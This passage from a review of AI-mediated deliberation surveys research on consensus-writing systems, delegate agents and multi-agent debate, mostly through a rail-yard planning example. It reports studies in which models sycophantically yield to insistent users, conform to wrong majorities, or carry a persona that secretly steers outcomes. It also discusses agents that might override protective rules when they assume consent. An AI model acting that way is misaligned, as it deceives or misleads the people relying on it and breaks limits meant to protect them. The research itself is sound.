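Flechtner accepts that people liked the statements but argues that there are two possible explanations. The participants may have taken in one another's reasons, or the machine may have found wording that was acceptable to people who still reasoned separately. The change in participants' opinions somewhat supports the first explanation. But people can move towards a well-written statement without understanding why others support it, and Tessler and colleagues did not measure meta-consensus.

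Other critics question the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be a search for consensus, so a system named after him that maximises agreement may conflict with his theory. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In the rail yard example, both groups could sign a statement that homes and open land both matter and that residents remain divided over the height of the buildings. That statement would be valuable, but the council couldn't use it to decide what to build.

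Participants' trust in the machine might also have affected the results, since they knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, Cohen and Kugelberg argue that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how its designers had tuned it and chosen its ranking method. If so, some of the support for the statements came from a belief that the machine was objective.

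The favourable result for minorities may not carry over to large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The models wrote their summaries without a simulated election or critiques, so the study doesn't contradict the earlier finding. It does show that language models represent minorities poorly by default, and that these extra steps have a lot to correct.

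Researchers also disagree about how much the simulated election contributes. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, and according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by several of the machine's developers, the election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no such benefit in simulations with a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B. Its main measure is how unlikely a statement seems from the viewpoint of the participant it suits least, so lower is better. The average was 15.54 with one draft and therefore no election, and 15.55 with an election among 50 drafts.

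The difference may lie in the reward model, since an election among many drafts can't help much if the system predicts the votes badly. Tessler and colleagues had trained their reward model on thousands of people's rankings, and it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model without that training.

For bigger groups, the developers' essay proposes deliberation in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But if 100 residents shared an unusual concern and were spread evenly across the tables, each would be the only person at their table who held it. The concern could disappear in the first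 layer without anyone noticing how many people shared it. Nobody has yet tested the layered version with people.

### Replacing the participants with agents

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that runs a similar process with delegate agents in place of people. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions when the user is away. It writes an opinion, reads the other agents' opinions, and can propose a group statement if it thinks an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze rule determines the winner.

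The discussions have no rounds and no automatic end. When an agent adds a new proposal, the software places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents reconsider. A user who disagrees can edit the agent's notes, opinion or ranking, and the website recalculates the result.

Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website ever revised one, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. This is a serious weakness, because the Habermas Machine's statements improved through participants' critiques. An agent can supply criticism on its user's behalf, but it will repeat any mistake it has already made about what the user thinks.

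Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. For ten discussions, two language models scored how practical each statement was and judged, for each agent, whether the statement fitted the user's views better than a standard statement written in one step.

| Method | Fitted the user better than the standard statement (GPT-5.4-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge) | Practicality, from 1 to 5 (same judges) |
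|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical. This is plausible, since everyone can support "the rail yard should serve the whole community", which settles nothing, while a plan for 90 flats and a small park will lose some supporters. However, the evidence depends heavily on which model judges the statements. GPT-5.4-mini rated the specific statements as unrepresentative, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them almost as representative as the agents' own. Low and colleagues didn't ask the users, who are the only people who could say which judge was right.

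### Direct exchange or a central coordinator?

In the Habermas Machine, everything passes through one system that decides how to phrase the options. In *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) warn that such a central coordinator can filter out minority views or favour its own. They propose a peer-to-peer pattern, in which all agents communicate directly with each other and none has authority over the result.

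Each agent argues for a different position. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a climate summit. One agent reads the news from a nationalist viewpoint and stresses energy independence, a second stresses climate action, and a third reports the concerns of developing countries. The agents exchange findings and try to agree on a summary.

A group like this might argue indefinitely, so the software tracks a consensus metric, a number that measures how far the agents are from a shared position. Discussion stops once they are close enough. If they are stuck or moving apart, the software nudges them towards a compromise. If that fails, it shows the user each agent's position and the remaining disagreement, and the user decides.

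The last step is the most useful part of the design, because it makes disagreement an acceptable result. The metric is harder to get right, and Pesare and colleagues don't specify one. If it counted only how many agents backed the same plan, the green-space agent could satisfy it by giving in, as in the example above. The Deliberative Reason Index would detect that, but it would require a new survey after every round. Whoever chooses the metric and writes the nudges has some of the power that the design takes from the coordinator.

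Direct exchange has practical drawbacks too. Five agents need 10 two-way connections, and 50 agents need 1,225. Each agent can also receive messages from all the others, including attempts at manipulation like those in the MIT competition.

A coordinator can protect private information. For tasks that involve personal data, Pesare and colleagues recommend a hub-and-spoke design, in which agents send only simplified facts to a coordinator and nothing to one another. A housing association's agent could tell the coordinator that the association can wait "less than a year" without revealing its loan repayments to the other side.

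| | Habermas Machine | Habermolt | Peer-to-peer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the proposals | A central model | The agents | The agents |
| How the group chooses | Simulated vote, then a vote by the people | Vote by the agents | Discussion |
| When it ends | After one round of critiques | No automatic end | When the metric shows agreement, or the agents stay stuck |
| What happens to disagreement | The statement may describe it | Users can edit their agent's contributions | A person sees it and decides |

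No experiment has compared these designs directly. Pesare and colleagues did not test their proposal. The people who read one another's opinions without a mediator didn't move closer together, but they couldn't reply to each other, so the result doesn't show that a coordinator works better than peer-to-peer deliberation.

### Training a model to reach agreement

These designs organise the discussion without changing the agents. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on discussions between opposed agents. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and 1,100 invented dilemmas, ranging from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

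For each dilemma, two copies of the model received conflicting personas from a list of 25 pairs. One agent might have to minimise cost while the other maximised quality, or one might follow rules strictly while the other improvised. The agents took turns for up to seven rounds, seeing only the two most recent rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on one concrete plan, though minor details could remain open.

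After an agreement, the model wrote a summary of the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Discussions that ended without agreement scored 0. The researchers ran each dilemma eight times and made the model more likely to repeat discussions that scored above the average for that dilemma.

During training, the share of test discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained model's solutions with the original model's, and the researchers counted only the comparisons in which it gave the same answer whichever solution came first. It preferred the trained model's solutions in 63% of these when the models' wording varied at random, and in 57% when the models always chose the most likely next word.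 The 57% figure varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence of improvement.

A model trained towards the same goal without any discussion did worse than the original at resolving conflicts. It won only about 40% of comparisons because it tended to write high-minded but impractical proposals. The model trained on discussions beat this one in 68% to 73% of comparisons. But the study didn't test each part of the training separately, so the improvement may have come from practising on dilemmas with opposed personas and not from the discussion itself.

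The reward also favours agreement for its own sake. Suppose six of the eight discussions score 4, one reaches a shallow compromise that scores 2, and one ends in an honest impasse that scores 0. The average is 3.25, so the compromise falls 1.25 points below it and the impasse 3.25 points below. Training would discourage the impasse 2.6 times as strongly as the compromise. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. Their score also doesn't measure how well a solution serves each persona, so an agent can give up its own side's main concern and still earn a high reward.

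Refusing to agree is sometimes the right answer. One persona in the list has to secretly steer the outcome towards a third party, and a partner that noticed this and refused to agree would score 0.

The study's example shows how an agreement can avoid a conflict instead of resolving it. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. Both agents can accept this, and GPT-5.2 preferred it to the original model's answer. But the proposal doesn't cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses, the only case in which the two values conflict.

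For a town, a better reward would give the agents credit for accurately explaining why the parties still disagree. It would also have to stop the agents from earning that credit by giving up too soon, for example by including a check for missed plans that both parties would have accepted.

### When is a full deliberation worth the effort?

Full deliberation over every minor dispute is impractical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes a way for an AI system to decide how much effort to put into a dispute. Contractualism is the view that the right decision is one the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. "Resource rational" means that the system should approximate this agreement with as little effort as the situation allows.

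The proposal describes two ways to save effort. The system can simulate a negotiation or reuse an old result instead of asking people to negotiate. It can also settle a general question once instead of deciding each case separately. Combining the two gives nine methods, shown here for the rail yard.

| What needs settling | People negotiate | The system simulates it | The system reuses an earlier result |
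|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Residents meet and choose a plan | It predicts which plan they would accept | It follows the decision on a similar site |
| How much each group's interests count | Residents agree on weights | It estimates the weights they would accept | It uses standing weights, such as equal ones |
| A general rule | The council debates a height limit | It asks what would happen if everyone followed the limit | It applies the existing limit |

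To choose a method, the system estimates the Nash product of each method's result and subtracts a penalty for the effort of reaching it. Suppose applying an existing height limit would lead to the low-rise plan, with a product of 30 and a penalty of 1. Simulating a negotiation would lead to the mid-rise plan, with a product of 36 and a penalty of 8. The scores are 30 − 1 = 29 for the height limit and 36 − 8 = 28 for the simulation, so the system should apply the height limit.

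Unlike Nash's rule, this formula depends on the units of each agent's scores. If the green-space agent's points double, the products become 60 and 72. The rule now gives 59 and the simulation 64, so the system should simulate a negotiation. Someone would have to fix a common scale for the benefits and the costs. The paper presents the formula as just one way to state the problem.

The researchers tested the general idea with four language models and 240 short cases. In the easy cases, following a rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. For example, an agent might decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner it can't contact.

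Models instructed to follow rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models instructed to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual and important the case was mostly used rules for the easy cases and simulation for the hard ones, and their accuracy and effort fell between the other two. The benefit was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

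The test favours simulation more than real life would. The researchers set the right answers by considering what the parties would agree to, which gave an advantage to models that reasoned the same way. In the hard cases, the absent person would always have consented. Real owners may have reasons for refusing that an agent doesn't know about, and Li and colleagues found that language models tend to mistake their own priorities for other people's. An agent confident that someone would agree could therefore break a rule that protects that person.

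The paper gives a safer example. A town bans noise after 10 pm, but every neighbour has accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party that will run late. An AI system that knew this could advise the police to make an exception. The neighbours have actually consented, so the system only has to confirm that they did.

For new disputes that involve many parties and need a definite settlement, such as the one over the rail yard, the paper recommends that people do the negotiating themselves. Agents could still simulate negotiations beforehand to find plans worth discussing. Existing rules would deal with the fences and parking spaces.

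## When AI agents agree, is the consensus real?

Before a town relies on simulated negotiations to find plans worth discussing, it needs to know whether the agents' agreement reflects the values they represent. If five agents with different values all recommend the mid-rise, they may have found a good compromise, or they may all run on a model that would have recommended the mid-rise whatever values it was given.

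Groups of agents agree more often than comparable groups of people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points when the model ran in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode, but their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, but the gap was almost the same when Shao compared groups with similar participation. Since the agents began with the people's answers, the extra agreement must have arisen later.

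### How artificial consensus arises

Agents that run on the same model share its training and leanings, whatever their instructions. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop".

A shared leaning can also influence a group's decision. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts and opposing yes-or-no positions on ethical dilemmas and news issues. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority's answer after three rounds of discussion matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Unrelated answers would match about half the time, or more often if both tended towards yes, so the model's leaning affects the group's decision but doesn't fully determine it.

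Another cause of false consensus is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer answers that agree with them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) tested how assistants respond when a user states a contested opinion and then insists on it without offering new evidence or arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. These rates may not carry over to group discussions, because an agent might resist another agent more than it resists a user.

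The order of speaking can produce agreement too, because agents that speak later hear the earlier verdicts before they give their own.

Each cause should respond to a different change in the set-up.

| Suspected cause | Test | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Ask each agent for its choice privately before the discussion, then repeat with another model | The agents already agree, and their choice changes with the model |
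| Agreeableness | Have the other agents repeat their position without giving reasons | Agents give way about as often as they do to real arguments |
| Order of speaking | Shuffle the order, or have everyone answer at once | The result depends on who spoke first |

Agreement before the discussion isn't enough to show that agents agree because of the model they run on, since one plan may really be best for everyone. That second explanation becomes much less likely if agents with the same values choose differently when run on another model.

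### Does an agent that gives in change its mind?

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internals to see whether the consensus was real. An agent first completed a factual statement alone, such as one naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer in 8% of cases, Gemma 4 E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama 3.1 8B in 90%.

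To answer correctly, the agent has to work out that the country is Spain, a word nobody in the conversation uses. Ni and Zou converted each model's internal activity into the words it was close to producing, and checked whether the correct link, such as Spain, was among the top 100. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, the correct link was in the top 100 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity. The difference was 22 to 24 points for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and only 3 for Llama.

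An agent can therefore state the majority's answer while still representing the premise behind its own answer. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, because the same agents also represented the premise behind the wrong answer. The questions were factual, so the result may not hold for disagreements about values.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when its own first answer was visible, but 89% of the time when that answer was replaced with a note saying only that it had submitted one.

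Uncertainty makes agents easier to sway. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a set of tasks conformed to a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Agents may be especially open to pressure on questions like the rail yard, which have no correct answer.

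### Debates about who is to blame

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate, mostly in pairs, who was at fault in 1,000 personal disputes. They chose the disputes that had most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one format, both models answered at the same time, saw each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns.

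| Model | Changed its first verdict when both answered at once | Effect of an earlier verdict in the same round on the odds of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 8.7 times higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–34% | 1.05 times higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33–41% | 5.2 times higher |

GPT-4.1 seemed to resist changing its position in one format and to conform in the other. An 8.7-fold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of giving a verdict to about 90%. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round, compared with only about 40% when the order was reversed.

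This fits Ni and Zou's result with the hidden answer. GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but readily adopted another model's verdict when it had not yet given one. Asking every agent to commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers is therefore an easy precaution.

Speaking order also affected the final verdict. When all three models took part, with GPT-4.1 speaking first and Claude last, they ended up clearing the person who posted the story in more than 70% of the cases. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

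Another model listed the values in each explanation. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often took up values that GPT-4.1 had used, such as respect for personal boundaries.

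The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered. But the listed values were each model's justification for its verdict, and a model that switched verdicts for any reason would need a new justification. A better test would be whether the adopted values also changed the model's verdict on an unrelated dispute.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the models to give some weight to reaching consensus. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. But agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Sometimes both models gave way at the same moment and swapped positions.

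The researchers ran each debate only once, and all three models are now well out of date. The exact rates probably won't apply to newer models, but the gap between the two formats shows that testing a model in one format isn't enough to measure how readily it conforms.

### A different model for each value

If a shared model causes artificial consensus, an obvious remedy is to use several models. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this in 120 deliberations on two policy questions. Three agents each argued for one option. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as safety, efficiency or simplicity, then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

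In some deliberations, every agent ran on the same small model, Mistral 7B, while in the others each evaluator ran on a different small model. Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, from 14.3% for the most even split possible to 100% when all seven chose the same option. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged how faithfully each evaluator had reasoned from its assigned value, and Sela gave the more faithful evaluators more weight.

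| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| Different models | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, weighted by faithfulness | 40.8% | 26.6% |

In the child-welfare case, the fall from 70.9% to 46.1% means that first-choice votes for the most popular option dropped from about 5.6 out of seven to about 4.5. That option, intensive support to keep families together, still won 32 of 35 deliberations. It offered families the most resources, so evaluators with different values had good reason to like it.

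The housing options were rent control, looser building rules and more public housing, and none was clearly best. When all the agents used Mistral 7B, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. When they used different models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and looser rules 3, and the rest were ties. A city that had used only Mistral 7B would have seen apparently broad support for public housing among agents with different values, but much of that support came from the choice of model.

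However, more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the agents represent residents' views more faithfully. Three of the evaluators had the same assigned value, safety, but behaved differently because they ran on different models. One consistently favoured established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Some of the added variety therefore came from the models' own leanings, which residents had not asked them to represent.

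The weighting was meant to correct for this, but it exposed a trade-off. In the child-welfare case, the least faithful evaluators mostly agreed with the majority, so giving them less weight made the result more varied. But in the housing case, the two most faithful perspectives both favoured looser building rules, so giving them more weight concentrated the result. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. Whoever judges the quality of the agents' reasoning can therefore decide the outcome, even without seeing how the agents voted.

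Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results. This is sensible because a large gap between them shows that some values had weaker advocates. A council could then look for a better model to advocate for those values before drawing conclusions.

Sela also tried showing evaluators one another's criticisms. The small models often switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, and even one relevant counter-argument could sway them. When Sela instead asked them to check their own reasoning against their assigned value, none changed its vote in ten trials. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, which may weigh objections better.

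The experiment can't fully separate the causes of consensus. Sela attributes the remaining agreement on child welfare mainly to persuasive arguments in the debate, partly because rewriting the options to sound more balanced made little difference. But the evaluators never voted before reading the debate, so they may have preferred the winning option all along.

### How different are the agents to begin with?

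In Flechtner's experiments, most of the similarity between agents' views existed before they deliberated. The experiments covered 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Before deliberation, the average distance between two members' survey answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. It was still only about 9.5 in groups that mixed models from different companies.

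Discussion brought the people slightly closer together, to 17.6, while the agents moved slightly apart, to between 6.8 and 6.9. Pressure during the discussion can't explain why these agents were so alike. Their shared training and instructions are more likely causes.

The transcripts showed little sign of a problem. The agents scored 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4 for respect, justification and engagement with others, close to the 2.98 scored by people in an earlier European deliberation. But the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures meta-consensus, rose by only 0.029 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.099 among people.

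The agents did best on practical questions. The index rose by about 0.24 in discussions of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell in those about Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The average gain across all topics was small enough that its range of plausible values included zero. Flechtner concludes that the agents mostly elaborate, politely and in detail, on a position they already share.

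Giving the agents personas based on real assembly members removed the similarity but didn't fix the reasoning. In 60 runs, the average distance between agents rose to 27.7, which is higher than among people. Their ratings of the considerations converged, but their rankings of the policies did not. In human assemblies both converge, and the rankings converge more. The index fell by 0.058, which could be due to chance.

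Flechtner suspects that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. Alternatively, the instruction to keep to their assigned viewpoint may have discouraged them from changing their rankings.

Checking each agent separately won't reveal this kind of sameness. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They scored how far apart the agents' answers were, from 0 (identical) to 100 (opposite ends of every scale). Real people's most common answers in the five countries scored 44.1. The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.1, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 25.1.

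A model's accuracy about individual countries had almost no connection with its diversity score (r = −0.12, where 0 means no relationship). Suppose two residents rate the importance of parks at 3 and 7 out of 10. If the agents answering for them both say 5, the disagreement disappears, and if they say 1 and 9, it doubles. A test of each agent's accuracy would score both pairs of answers the same, because every answer is off by 2 points.

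Xu and colleagues also scored every way of assigning the 18 models to the five countries, about 1.89 million combinations. The most diverse mixture scored only 1.65 points above the best single model and about six points below the human figure. Sela found a much larger benefit from mixing, probably in part because Sela compared mixed groups with one particular small model instead of the best one available. A town might get much of the benefit of mixing by testing several models and avoiding those that understate differences.

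Letting the agents see each other's answers made them slightly better at representing their own countries but also more alike. That loss of diversity matters for decisions because, when agents allocated a simulated public budget, the more diverse groups spread the money over a wider range of priorities.

A mix of values in a group can also help keep the agents' values stable. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. Each agent got its values by reflecting on a story about an ethical dilemma. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community. In communities with a mix of values, the agents' values stayed more stable and their rules were more creative, though extreme differences made the communities unstable.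 The agents never had to settle on one option, so the study didn't test whether their values would stay stable under pressure to agree.

### How early agreement buries information

Agreement can also be a problem when the agents want the same thing, because it may end the discussion before they have shared what they know. Suppose four agents are assessing the towers. All four know the same three facts in favour, and each also knows one fact against that the others don't. Each agent prefers the towers because it knows three reasons for and only one against, but together they know four against.

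Discussion won't necessarily correct this, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a private one with probability 0.3. On average, the group hears 2.3 facts for the towers and 1.2 against. Each agent also hears the other three reach the same conclusion, which looks like independent support but rests on the same facts. If they stop as soon as they agree, the remaining objections never come up.

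Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, such as hiring, investment and buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong one of two options, but facts known only to individual agents should have shown that the other was right. The agents discussed the problem and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

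A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could draw the right conclusion. The groups failed to pool the evidence or to give it enough weight. The same thing happens in human groups, where people don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

Wan and colleagues tracked how facts disappear as agents discuss an issue. They divided the background to each issue into short statements, marked the ones that could change the judgment, and spread them among the agents. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of these critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message.

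Some of this loss comes from ordinary summarising, but interaction made it worse. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they talked to one another, compared with 19% when they wrote three rounds without seeing one another's messages. Specific facts were more likely to disappear than general ones. In the rail yard example, "the towers would shade the playground until 11 am in winter" might become "some residents have concerns about sunlight", which is easier to dismiss.

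A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. The improvement may have come from including models that lose fewer facts rather than from the mixing itself, since all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups kept 65% and 72% in fully connected discussions. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that the accuracy of a group's consensus depends on the ability of the model most of its agents use, though groups running on one model converge faster.

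Agents told to be stubborn kept disagreeing, but they still lost facts. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence and checking it before the group concludes. They haven't tested this, but it addresses the problem more directly than trying to keep the agents apart.

### Should agents try to agree at all?

These results have sharpened a dispute over what deliberating agents should aim for. One view is that they should try to converge, because a group eventually has to act. Both sides in the rail yard case would prefer any of the four plans to leaving the yard derelict, so agents that only restated their differences would serve neither side. Lasting disagreement also favours whichever side can more easily wait.

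Convergence makes particular sense for questions of fact. Sela cites earlier research in which mixing different models did not reduce agreement on tasks with correct answers, presumably because the evidence led them all to the same answer. Agents that disagree about how many flats fit on the site should keep checking until they agree.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue for keeping disagreements about values visible. An assistant that agrees with each user may appear balanced across the population, but each person hears only their own view repeated. The researchers want an agent to acknowledge that its view is one of several, point out where values conflict, and change its position only when it has a new reason.

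They scored how well models did this when a user put pressure on them. A reply scored 0 if any of the three elements was missing and 1 if all were fully present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14. When Claude changed its position, raters judged that it had a good reason 18% of the time and had simply given in 49% of the time, with the rest in between. Claude did best on disputes that facts could settle and worst on personal relationships.

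In the rail yard case, this approach would show the council whether the green-space agent accepted the mid-rise because it found an argument convincing or because the other agents kept insisting. But someone has to decide what counts as a good reason. The raters looked for an explicit piece of evidence, argument or value, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this could penalise a person who defers to lived experience or an oral tradition. A model trained to raise its score might also learn to add "others may disagree" to every reply.

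Flechtner prefers meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. The best argument for it is that it helps a council decide when the parties still disagree, without either side having to pretend that the other has persuaded it. If both groups accept that the dispute is about how much of the site to build on, the council knows what it is deciding and can tell how each group is likely to react to a fifth plan.

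Meta-consensus among AI agents can be artificial too. Agents that run on the same model may connect considerations to choices in the same way from the start, without having worked through a real difference. Flechtner also notes that the index can't distinguish agents that integrate one another's views from agents that imitate the pattern, and that it doesn't account for differences in power.

Whether agents should seek agreement or report their differences depends partly on who has the authority to decide. Residents who compromise on the rail yard give up something of their own, and they can judge whether the settlement is worth it. Agents that only advise a council don't need to reach a settlement, so they lose little by reporting that they disagree. If they all recommend the same plan, the council should ask for their private first choices and repeat the exercise with another model before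 treating the result as evidence of what residents would accept.

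## How have AI agents been used to draw up land-use plans?

Since 2023, researchers have built AI systems that produce land-use plans for real districts, in which software agents play planners, developers and residents. Land-use planning is hard for these agents. A town may have only one disused rail yard, so it can't give each group its own site. Whatever it builds may stand for decades, and the people affected include neighbours, shopkeepers, commuters and tenants who haven't moved to the town yet. These groups also care about things that can't be measured on a common scale. Some residents may want new homes, some may want to keep an old engine shed for its history, and others may want to protect the bats that roost in it.

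A dispute is easier to settle when it covers more land. *Land in Conflict*, a guide to land-use mediation (Nolon, Ferguson and Field, 2013), includes an example from California. In 1993, the US government listed a small songbird, the California gnatcatcher, as endangered, which halted building on several hundred thousand acres. After years of negotiation, developers gave up land for nature reserves in return for permission to build elsewhere. That trade was possible because thousands of parcels were at stake. It would be harder on a single rail yard, where most of the land that becomes a park can't also hold homes.

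### How human mediators work

In most American planning decisions, an applicant files a plan, a local board reviews it, the public comments and officials decide. Nolon and colleagues think this works well for routine cases but badly for controversial ones. Neighbours can speak at a hearing but can't discuss anything with the developer, who has already paid for detailed drawings and is reluctant to change them. Their book cites a study of Vermont's environmental court, in which roughly half the disputes had reached the court without any attempt to negotiate a settlement.

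The alternative it recommends has four steps:

1. A neutral person interviews the people affected, in confidence, to learn who they are and what they care about. This can take 10 conversations or 100.
2. The mediator and the parties design a process that suits the dispute.
3. The parties gather facts together, invent options and narrow them down.
4. They turn any agreement into a formal application, which the planning board reviews like any other.

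In the interviews, mediators look for the interest behind each position. A neighbour might insist on no more than 50 parking spaces because they worry about getting stuck in traffic on the way home. A better junction might solve that without limiting parking. The parties also choose their experts jointly, because residents are unlikely to trust a traffic study that the developer commissioned alone.

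One of the book's cases closely resembles the rail yard. In Somerville, Massachusetts, residents objected to dense building on a former industrial site called MaxPak, citing noise, traffic, air pollution and contaminated soil. The city required the developer to consult the residents. A year of planning led to a preliminary plan for 199 homes surrounded by green space, which won approval in 2008.

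Other cases ended without a final agreement. Mediation over a salt dock in Chelsea, Massachusetts, still repaired relationships and produced some measures to reduce the harm. In Manchester, Vermont, residents discussed a proposed wind farm and then narrowly voted to spend money opposing it. Nolon and colleagues are experienced practitioners who chose the cases to illustrate their method, so the book is better at explaining what mediators do than at measuring how much they help. It still sets a useful standard for AI planning systems. Mediators start by finding out who is affected and why they care, while many of these systems have those answers supplied in advance.

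### Agents that vote on land

Qian, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *AI Agent as Urban Planner*, tested their system on Kendall Square, a technology district in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They divided the area into 749 parcels and picked out the ones ready for change, such as vacant plots and old factories. Five kinds of agent then voted on how to use each parcel. The agents learned how to vote through reinforcement learning.

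Part of the reward depended on how much each agent gained from each type of land use. The researchers chose these values themselves:

| Agent | Homes | Offices | Green space | Commercial | Public facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-income residents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle-income residents | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
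| High-income residents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this table, low-income residents gain nothing from new homes, so the agent would learn to vote against housing on behalf of people who may badly need it. Training could not correct this error, but interviews with a few people looking for affordable homes probably would have.

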